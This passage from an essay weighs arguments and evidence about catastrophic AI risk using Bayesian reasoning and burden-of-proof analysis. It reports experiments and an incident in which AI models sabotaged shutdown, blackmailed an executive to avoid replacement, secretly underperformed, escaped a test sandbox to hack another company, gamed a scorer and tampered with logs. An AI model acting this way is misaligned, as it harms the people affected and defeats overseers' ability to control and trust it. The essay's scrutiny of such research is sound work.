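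Someone whose optimism depends on AI stalling should expect to become less optimistic if progress continues. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance to AI stalling, 25 per cent to advanced AI being kept under control, 5 per cent to its being harmless even without control, and 20 per cent to catastrophe. If AI does not stall, only the last three outcomes remain. They had 50 per cent between them, so her probability of catastrophe doubles to 40 per cent, although she has learned nothing about whether advanced AI is safe.

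### Andreessen's optimism

Andreessen used the maxim against people who fear AI, but his own predictions are hardly modest. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay published by his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he calls AI possibly "the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" and its development a moral obligation. He also complains, as he did on Fridman's podcast, that the worriers have no testable hypothesis, and he asks what would falsify their claim. He should answer the same question about his title, because it is unclear whether mass unemployment or a war caused by AI would refute it or only show that AI hadn't saved the world yet.

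Marc Andreessen's main reason for thinking AI safe is that it isn't alive. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", because AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to struggle for survival. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports his remark that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

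He is right that AI has no evolved instinct for survival. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still captures its opponent's pieces. Swoboda and colleagues describe the usual reply: a system built to achieve almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. That argument may fail for the systems companies actually build, but the comparison with a toaster doesn't refute it.

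Andreessen (2023) also assures readers that people own and control AI "like any other technology". No earlier technology could plan, so the more powerful he expects AI to become, the less he can rely on this comparison. He wouldn't need extraordinary evidence to defend the much weaker claim that AI will probably be useful and probably won't kill everyone.

### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

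Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are about as confident in the other direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to ban such work by treaty and think this could still succeed, but they give benign outcomes almost no chance once superintelligence exists. Even someone who began by giving those outcomes a 50 per cent chance would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to be 99 per cent sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

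They argue that developers don't choose an AI's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and the AI ends up with whatever inner drives happened to produce that behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants and gave them a taste for sugar, and people later invented sweeteners with no nutritional value. They conclude that a superintelligence would want something strange, and that very few strange goals are best achieved by keeping humans alive.

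If that last step depends on counting possible goals, it has the same flaw as giving equal shares to possible outcomes. Most possible strings of words are gibberish, but language models rarely write gibberish, because training doesn't choose at random. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training selects for good behaviour during training, and a system with the wrong goals might behave just as well. This is a good reason to think developers could fail without noticing, but it doesn't establish how often they would.

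Reviewers objected to other steps. Clara Collier wrote in the magazine *Asterisk* that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that the book does little to defend. William MacAskill objected that an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily be lethal, and that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations and retrain it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress would not remove the central difficulty. At some point, developers will build the first system strong enough to take over. They will have learned only from weaker systems, whose failures people survived, and if those lessons don't carry over, nobody gets a second attempt. A mistake then might be fatal, but the argument doesn't show that a mistake is nearly certain, especially if each system differs only a little from the last.

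They defend their confidence by saying that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. We can do this because people have watched ice melt many times and physicists have a well-tested theory of heat. We have no comparable observations or theory for predicting what superintelligent systems will want.

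### The best case for a benign default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised estimates of existential risk, also make the best case for expecting a benign outcome. They published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and other powerful technologies did, and that people will mostly stay in control of it.

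They restated the argument that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A new ability in the laboratory affects society only after companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Any of these stages can take years. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Since AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, people have many opportunities to intervene.

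Narayanan and Kapoor also separate control from alignment, which means giving an AI the right goals and values. A bank doesn't have to be sure each cashier is honest, because it can limit what cashiers handle and audit the tills. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can similarly control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, Yudkowsky and Soares could be correct about the strange goals and still wrong about the outcome. This argument is therefore much better than Andreessen's, which depends on AI having no goals of its own.

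Many of the bottlenecks that slow AI adoption should delay good uses more than bad ones. Narayanan told Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks would delay AI's good and bad effects alike. But criminals don't wait until a product is reliable and lawful, as a hospital does, and an AI system that had escaped its operators wouldn't either.

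Unlike most optimists, the two men make predictions that others can test. They say that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that a trained team with simple software can get nearly all the useful information from the data in forecasting, so more computing power would add little, unlike in chess.

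In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of his co-forecasters. Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to match or exceed the best people at virtually everything in 2027. He and his co-forecasters expect AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conceded, however, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that such a loop would make this more likely.

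The two camps later published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy such systems within ten years. The three forecasters who signed the statement thought it more likely than not that developers would do so, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

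Both camps also say that nobody has solved alignment, that current methods will keep producing misaligned systems, and that people should never give an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They disagree about whether control alone would be enough. The forecasters expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is conditional. They call it a prescription as well as a prediction, so it depends partly on people following their advice and keeping AI under close control. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement.

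Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, cites early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

With those conditions, the forecast of a benign outcome isn't extraordinary, but it mostly concerns a world in which superhuman AI doesn't arrive soon. Showing that superhuman AI would also be safe if it arrived within ten years requires more evidence than the history of electricity.

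### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts confident forecasts on both sides. His Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He concludes that the right response to predictions of a high existential risk is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also warns that describing how a society is destroyed is much easier than describing how it adapts, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

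Cowen still thinks the danger deserves attention, and he supports alignment research and has funded some of it. But he thinks the calm of recent decades is ending whatever we do, so we can't choose to keep things as they are. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks, and he fears that China will take the lead if America waits. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, an interview he shared two months later, Cowen (2023) argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk.

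Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, but nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander is unsure how Cowen gets from uncertainty to a low risk, but suggests some possibilities. Cowen might be relying on how rarely anything has threatened to wipe out humanity, which raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Or he might be treating a claim as having no chance of being true until someone proves it. Alexander says that doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, although nobody had yet studied the question.

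Or Cowen might be assigning equal probability to each scenario on a long list. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could be dead. If we can think of a hundred possibilities, and they kill us in one of them, the chance that they kill us would be 1 per cent. But then we could lower the figure just by thinking of more possibilities.

Cowen's own wording is easier to defend than that. Any detailed story about the future is indeed unlikely, but more than one such story could end in catastrophe. If there are a hundred stories, each with a 1 per cent chance, and twenty of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent, although every story is "a distant possibility".

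The charge still applies to only part of what Cowen wrote. His claim that we can't stand still is about what to do, and it would apply even if the risk were substantial. But it depends on how large the risk is, since a plunge that makes sense at 0.1 per cent may not make sense at 30 per cent. His agnosticism also conflicts with his prediction that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad, because if nobody can foresee the consequences, he can't either.

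Alexander's alternative, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, has problems too. Applied separately to the four outcomes, that rule would give them a total of 200 per cent. He doesn't use it for AI himself. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, but the only support he gives for that figure in the post is that he has thought about the question a lot. He is right that uncertainty can't make catastrophe improbable, but it can't justify a figure of 33 per cent either.

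## What evidence has been offered and whether it is strong enough

Step (3) of the argument is that the evidence for AI catastrophe isn't extraordinary. Judging that by Bayes' rule means asking how likely each finding would be if no catastrophe were coming. Some critics think this can't be done until the people who fear AI offer a testable hypothesis or a formal model.

### Testing part of the claim

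In his 2023 essay for Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen asks how we would know that we were "getting into a danger zone", and says the main answer he hears is "You can't prove it won't happen!" If nobody had a better answer, he would be right to dismiss the claim, because nobody can prove that about any possible event.

Nobody can safely test the whole claim. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers can't ethically "test to failure" when a failure could destroy civilisation. Scientists who think a nuclear war would cause worldwide famine have the same problem, but they can still measure how high the smoke from large fires rises and how crops respond to cold.

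We can divide the claim about AI in a similar way. Researchers can test whether today's systems pursue goals that nobody intended, deceive people, or act without authorization, but not whether far more capable systems would do so on a scale that permanently ended human control. Still, if tests of increasingly capable systems kept finding none of this behaviour, the case for catastrophe would lose much of its support.

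This works only if people who fear AI accept good results as well as bad ones. If a failure makes us think a system is more likely to be dangerous, a pass has to make us think it is less likely. Navaie warns that an advanced system may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. That goes too far, unless something else about the pass looks suspicious. Suppose we give a system a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that 95 per cent of harmless systems would pass a test, but so would 80 per cent of dangerous ones, because most of them hide what they do. A failure raises our estimate to 31 per cent, and a pass lowers it to 8.6 per cent, so the pass is weak evidence of safety.

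### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Tyler Cowen asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk of AI catastrophe is fairly high. GPT-4 suggested Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on malicious uses of AI, but neither was what he wanted. He had looked at Carlsmith's report, and it didn't count either. He also asked people who ought to know of such papers, and one replied "zero". Cowen argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent, or 80, or even 30, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. He asked young readers what they would infer from the absence of such papers, but added that it didn't make the claims wrong.

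Cowen made the same request of Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). Hendrycks had argued that evolution would probably favour AI systems over people, and put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen wanted a model that included two simple features. The first was that people keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, so selection should favour pleasing systems, at least early on. The second was that people can reward an AI for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in one that shirks.

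Those are reasonable things to ask of someone who is 80 per cent sure. But a model that included them could support either conclusion, depending on how well people can tell a good system from one that only seems good.

According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, Cowen said on the EconTalk podcast that in about twenty years of serious discussion nobody had produced a model of how AI would end the world. He compared AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can examine the models, dispute their assumptions and check them against data. One reader then built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at overseeing it. The reader says Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. Cowen was right, because a model without data only shows what follows from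 its assumptions.

Others thought the request for a model was itself misguided. In a discussion of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’*, a reader imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees might pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, so a forecaster would have had to make up a story about the invention of weapons. The example is persuasive partly because we know how things turned out. Someone could have told an equally good story about many species that never became dangerous.

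Another reader in the same discussion wanted a narrower model of how much more capable an AI becomes as people invest more in improving it. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run, can repeatedly compile improved versions of itself, but the gains soon become trivial. Knowing which of the two AI resembles would settle much of the dispute about sudden leaps in ability.

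Marginal Revolution (2023) also carried a reply from Richard Ngo, who was then working on governance at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that researchers hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He meant his own paper to establish that power-seeking AI was a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who accepted that would want to investigate it, whether they put the chance nearer 10 or 90 per cent. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support Hendrycks's figure of 80 per cent.

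### Why a simple model may miss the danger

The model may be missing for some reason other than a lack of effort or a lack of danger. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) take no position on whether AI will kill everyone, but ask what a model would need to contain for us to find out. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

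Suppose someone argues that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument. Kovarik and colleagues looked for similar omissions by breaking one argument for their hypothesis into four steps and asking what a model would need to represent each one.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
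|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | "Human" and "harm" are not ready-made labels | A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | The AI can alter or dismantle nearly anything | A virtual conference centre made of fixed parts |
| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
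| A powerful AI gets round any restrictions | It can use other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or exploit something its designers didn't know | A copy of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

A rigorous result also requires that experts can find the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is the best. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world. Each feature in the table seems to make the model more complex, so a model with all of them may be too complex to solve. Experiments might give an answer, but they could require building the powerful systems whose safety is in doubt. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it is real.

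They don't prove this. They say only that it "seems" so, and they accept that researchers might divide the problem into parts simple enough to analyse separately. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be possible in practice.

Still, their analysis weakens the inference Cowen invited. If nobody could produce an adequate model even of a real danger, the lack of one is only weak evidence against the danger. Suppose the chance of lacking a model is 100 per cent if the danger is imaginary and 90 per cent if it is real. The absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers the probability of the danger from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. The difficulty of modelling a danger doesn't make it more likely to exist either. A simple model in which AI is safe would be just as uninformative.

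### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) surveyed what researchers knew at about the time Cowen and Andreessen were complaining. It found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and much stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

The evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal without doing what people meant. One database held more than 70 examples. In one, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Some cases also caused real harm. In 2019 a health-care system used the cost of patients' care to predict how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients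 because less had been spent on the Black patients' care.

None of these examples of AI systems gaming their targets came close to a catastrophe, and we would expect to see them whether or not AI eventually causes one. People game their targets too, as when schools teach to the test. The likelihood ratio for AI catastrophe is therefore close to 1, although the examples do show that a computer program can do things its makers did not intend.

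Hadshar found less evidence of systems learning the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. But nobody could look inside the agent to see whether it had a goal or was just following a crude rule. Every example she found came from a demonstration, not a system in use.

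The theory of power-seeking was much more developed than the observational evidence for it. Resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, and mathematicians had proved that, in certain simple settings, most reward functions (rules for scoring an agent's behaviour) make it best for the agent to keep many options open. The proof doesn't show which of these reward functions real training resembles. Some language models had said they would like power or would prefer not to be shut down, but they may only have been imitating their training text. Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes.

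She also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. One guessed that the case was 60 per cent theory and 40 per cent experiments. Another agreed that details of what current AI can do hardly mattered to their view. This researcher conceded that "really smart people" had a good point when they objected that anyone who accepted this kind of evidence would also have to believe many other people with crazy-sounding claims. Though the researcher fears AI, they agreed that such evidence is weaker and "easier to spoof", which is close to Sagan's maxim.

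### Experiments since then

The theory hasn't changed much, but researchers now have far more observations of deception and disobedience in AI systems. Three experiments published in 2025 show how much the results depend on experimental design.

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave AI systems easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The systems could edit the file that controlled the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the systems had also been instructed to complete the problems. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and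 reported that some, including xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes interfered after being explicitly instructed not to.

We would expect the original result from a system that handles conflicting instructions badly, whether or not AI will lead to catastrophe. The later result is harder to explain this way, but a system can put finishing a task above everything else without having survival as a goal.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put sixteen models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The story also looks contrived, and the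 models may have treated it as fiction. Yet Claude blackmailed him 55 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if the models were only playing a part, although a model's stated beliefs may not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train deception out of two models. They measured covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly underperforming, in 26 kinds of test that they hadn't used in training. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. This seems to support the view that developers will fix such problems as they find them. However, the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be under test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made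 them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

These experiments are strong evidence that some AI systems deceive people and disobey instructions under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence of catastrophe, because researchers who test enough scenarios will probably find some bad behaviour even in systems that never do serious harm.

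It is also unclear how far to trust the results. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample was small, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and he coded all the papers himself. Nine of the ten included a proper discussion of their limitations. The dispute over Palisade's experiment shows why replication matters, because adding one sentence changed the result.

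### The Hugging Face incident

David Shapiro dismissed demonstrations of bad behaviour as artificial experiments. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls meant to cut them off from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

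OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way of cheating that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. He says they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

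noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to be working alone in a sealed-off environment. It also reports that 700 of them joined the attack.

Press reports in July said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. METR's investigators inferred a slightly different motive, that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They found no sign of a plan to gain power for its own sake, at least in the published summaries. Some agents refused to take part, including one described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that called the activity malicious.

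Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says the behaviour began more than two months earlier. The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' records are not fully reliable evidence of what they did and why.

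This is stronger evidence than any of the experiments, because nobody wrote a script that led the agents to another company's systems. It also fills part of the gap that Hadshar found in 2023. The agents gained access and resources they hadn't been given while pursuing a goal nobody intended, which roughly matches the theory's account of how power-seeking would begin. But they sought this power for a test score, and people stopped them.

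### Three ways to explain it away

A sceptic can say that the test was badly set up. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and rewarded them for a score, so it is unsurprising that they hacked the scoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. All this makes the incident more likely in a future where AI turns out well, so it is weaker evidence of catastrophe. But the test did have boundaries, and the agents crossed them. Developers also have to test a system somewhere to find out whether it is dangerous, and a dangerous test environment is itself a problem.

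Another explanation is ordinary carelessness about security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. On this view, the remedy is better security. OpenAI concluded that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the behaviour's origins in May. The two explanations are compatible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay safe by controlling AI even if its goals are wrong. The incident shows that a leading company with strong reasons to apply such control failed to do so for weeks, though it doesn't show that control is impossible.

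In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a deeper objection, that training has not produced deception aimed at self-serving goals. He argues that genes have something like interests because their own survival depends on what they do, whereas a language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone once people are using it. The incident seems to support him. An employee of Hugging Face who helped write its account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do.

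But the central claim of the argument for catastrophe is that a capable system may do great harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, even one that isn't self-serving. The agents harmed Hugging Face this way. Boudry's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will come to hate us or long for freedom, but a poor one to someone who fears a very capable system with a badly chosen goal.

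### How strong the evidence is

The likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the incident's probability in a future where AI turns out well, even if a coming catastrophe would make the incident certain. If something like the Hugging Face break-in had an even chance of happening by 2026 in such a future, the ratio is at most 2. To get a ratio of 5, we would have to think the chance was no higher than 20 per cent.

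An even chance doesn't seem too high to me, given that companies were training AI to hack and running it in large numbers with weak barriers. People who expect AI to stay under control usually also expect early failures that developers learn from.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. If most of them have the same cause, such as training that rewards a high score however the system gets it, cases after the first few add little new evidence, though they do make it hard to call the Hugging Face incident a freak accident.

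Suppose, though, that all the experiments and incidents since 2023 together have a likelihood ratio of 5, a figure nobody has measured. The table shows how people with different priors would then change their minds. The last column shows the result if they later saw a second, independent body of evidence of the same strength.

| Probability before | After a ratio of 5 | After a second ratio of 5 |
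|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% |

So the same evidence can leave one person nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe and another thinking the chance is more than one in three. The evidence widens the gap between the top and bottom rows from about 10 percentage points to about 35, though their odds still differ by a factor of 111, as they did at the start. A critic in the top row can correctly say that the evidence isn't extraordinary, and a worried person in the bottom row can correctly say that it has more than tripled her estimate.

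In practice, people also disagree about the ratio. Someone who expected AI systems to misbehave learns little when they do. Carlsmith's estimate shows this. Without his sixth step, which is partly an ethical claim, his probabilities for the other five multiply to a 5.4 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.5 per cent. If we learned for certain that one step had happened, we would divide the total by the probability we had given that step. The third step is that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive. Carlsmith gave this 40 per cent, so proof of it would raise his total to 13.5 per cent. The superforecasters gave it 58 per cent, so their total would rise only to about 0.9 per cent. Their doubts were about later steps, in which damage grows into a permanent loss of control, and no experiment or incident has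 tested those.

Step (3) therefore holds against the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. Even from a prior of 10 per cent, that claim needs a ratio in the hundreds, and no evidence found so far comes close. The step is much less convincing against the claim that the chance of catastrophe is too high to ignore. A ratio of 5 raises a prior of 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent, and a prior of 10 per cent needs no new evidence. A critic who accepts a ratio of 5 can dismiss this weaker claim for lack of evidence only if her prior is about 0.1 per cent or less, and she has to defend that prior.

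### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence may not come in time. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and about a hundred other experts helped write, called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. AI can improve so quickly that governments have to decide about a risk before they have much scientific evidence of it. Measures they take early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared or make some measures impossible.

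The dilemma is especially serious for a loss of control. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent would need to see something that almost never happens in a benign future to reach even odds. An AI system that took over important computers and kept control of them for months despite a determined effort to remove it might qualify. By then, though, people would be relying on the system being unable to keep control permanently. Weaker signs, like the break-in at Hugging Face, come earlier and are safer to learn from, but they are easier to explain away.

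The possibility that proof would come too late doesn't make catastrophe more probable. People could say the same of any imagined disaster, and most imagined disasters never happen. But a critic who promises to change her mind when the evidence is good enough should be able to answer a version of Andreessen's question by naming evidence that would persuade her and that she could observe while there was still time to respond.

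## Who carries the burden of proof

A critic who finds the evidence of danger inconclusive may add that it isn't her job to improve it. Step (5) of the argument places the burden of proof on those who claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, so she wins by default if they can't meet it.

The nature of a burden of proof depends on what people are trying to do. In an inquiry, they want to know what is true. In a debate, they have to defend what they say. In a decision, they need a rule for what to do while the matter is unproved. Step (5) stops looking obvious once we ask which of these it is about.

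### Burdens in an inquiry

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that when people only want the truth, neither side should normally carry a heavier burden than the other. Making a view the default means accepting it on less evidence than its rivals need, which is usually a bad way to find out whether it is true.

Dare and Kingsbury use the cause of stomach ulcers as their example. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. In 1983 two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of Marshall's studies, every patient with a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society received 67 submissions for its annual meeting that year and rejected only eight, including Marshall's. A trial in 1988 confirmed the role of the bacterium, but America's National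 Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had made the acid theory a default that only overwhelming evidence could overturn.

They accept that people with a new theory usually have more work to do, but say this is because supporters of the old theory have already met the same burden of proof. An airline that calls its planes safe can point to decades of flights. Nobody has such a record for machines more capable than people, so "superhuman AI will be safe" isn't an established theory. Yampolskiy repeats an argument from a list by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that nobody worries about proving horses safe although they are stronger than we are, so nobody needs to prove AI safe. But people have kept horses for thousands of years and know fairly well how dangerous they are.

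If AI catastrophe has a low prior probability, the pessimist needs stronger evidence, but the critic can't justify the low prior by saying that the burden of proof is on the pessimist.

### Burdens in a debate

The usual rule in argument is that whoever asserts something must support it when challenged. Michael Rescorla's *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether this rule has exceptions. "Dialectical foundationalists" think some assertions need no defence just because somebody challenges them, while "dialectical egalitarians" think every assertion needs a defence when challenged. If I say that I have two hands, a foundationalist might say I need not defend the claim until someone gives a reason to doubt it. Rescorla defends a broadly egalitarian view.

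On that view, the rule doesn't settle the argument about AI, because "it is dangerous" and "it is safe enough to build" are both assertions. Foundationalism would help the critic of catastrophe claims only if "it is safe enough to build" needed no defence. It is plausible that a claim needs no defence when anyone can see that it is true or everyone already knows it, but not when it is a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

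A skeptic who says only "I'm not convinced" takes no view about AI, so she has no burden of proof. That is a respectable position. But if she adds that the fear is baseless, or that companies can safely carry on, she has made a claim of her own and needs to support it.

People have tried other ways of assigning the burden of proof. A character in a dialogue by the philosopher George Berkeley says it belongs to whoever "has the affirmative". But much the same prediction can be phrased affirmatively, as "AI will take control", or negatively, as "we will not keep control". In experiments by Jeremy Bailenson that Dare and Kingsbury cite, people tended to give the burden to whoever started the argument. That could be the researchers who first warned about superintelligence or the companies that announced they would build it. Sagan gave the burden to "those who make the proposals", but here both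 sides make proposals, one to build superintelligence and the other to prevent it from being built.

### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, Solum (1994) discusses Richard Gaskins's thesis that modern debate is full of arguments that use ignorance, especially about values, to shift the burden of proof to an opponent.

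People on both sides of the AI debate treat a lack of proof that a claim is true as proof that it is false. A critic might argue that AI won't cause a catastrophe because nobody has shown that it will, while a pessimist might argue that people can't control a superintelligence because nobody has shown that they can.

Some arguments from ignorance are reasonable, as Walton held. His *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (2009) treats burden of proof and presumption as fundamental to any precise theory of argument. Whether an argument from ignorance is reasonable depends on how hard people have looked for evidence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a house has dry rot, and a surveyor who lifts the floorboards would find any rot 95 per cent of the time. If he finds none, the probability of rot falls to about 5 per cent. If he only looks through the letterbox, he would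 find any rot 10 per cent of the time, so finding none lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent.

Researchers have no superintelligent systems to test for catastrophic behaviour, so the lack of proof that AI is dangerous is weak evidence that it is safe. The lack of a proven method of control is also fairly weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked for one, and not for long.

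### Burdens in a decision

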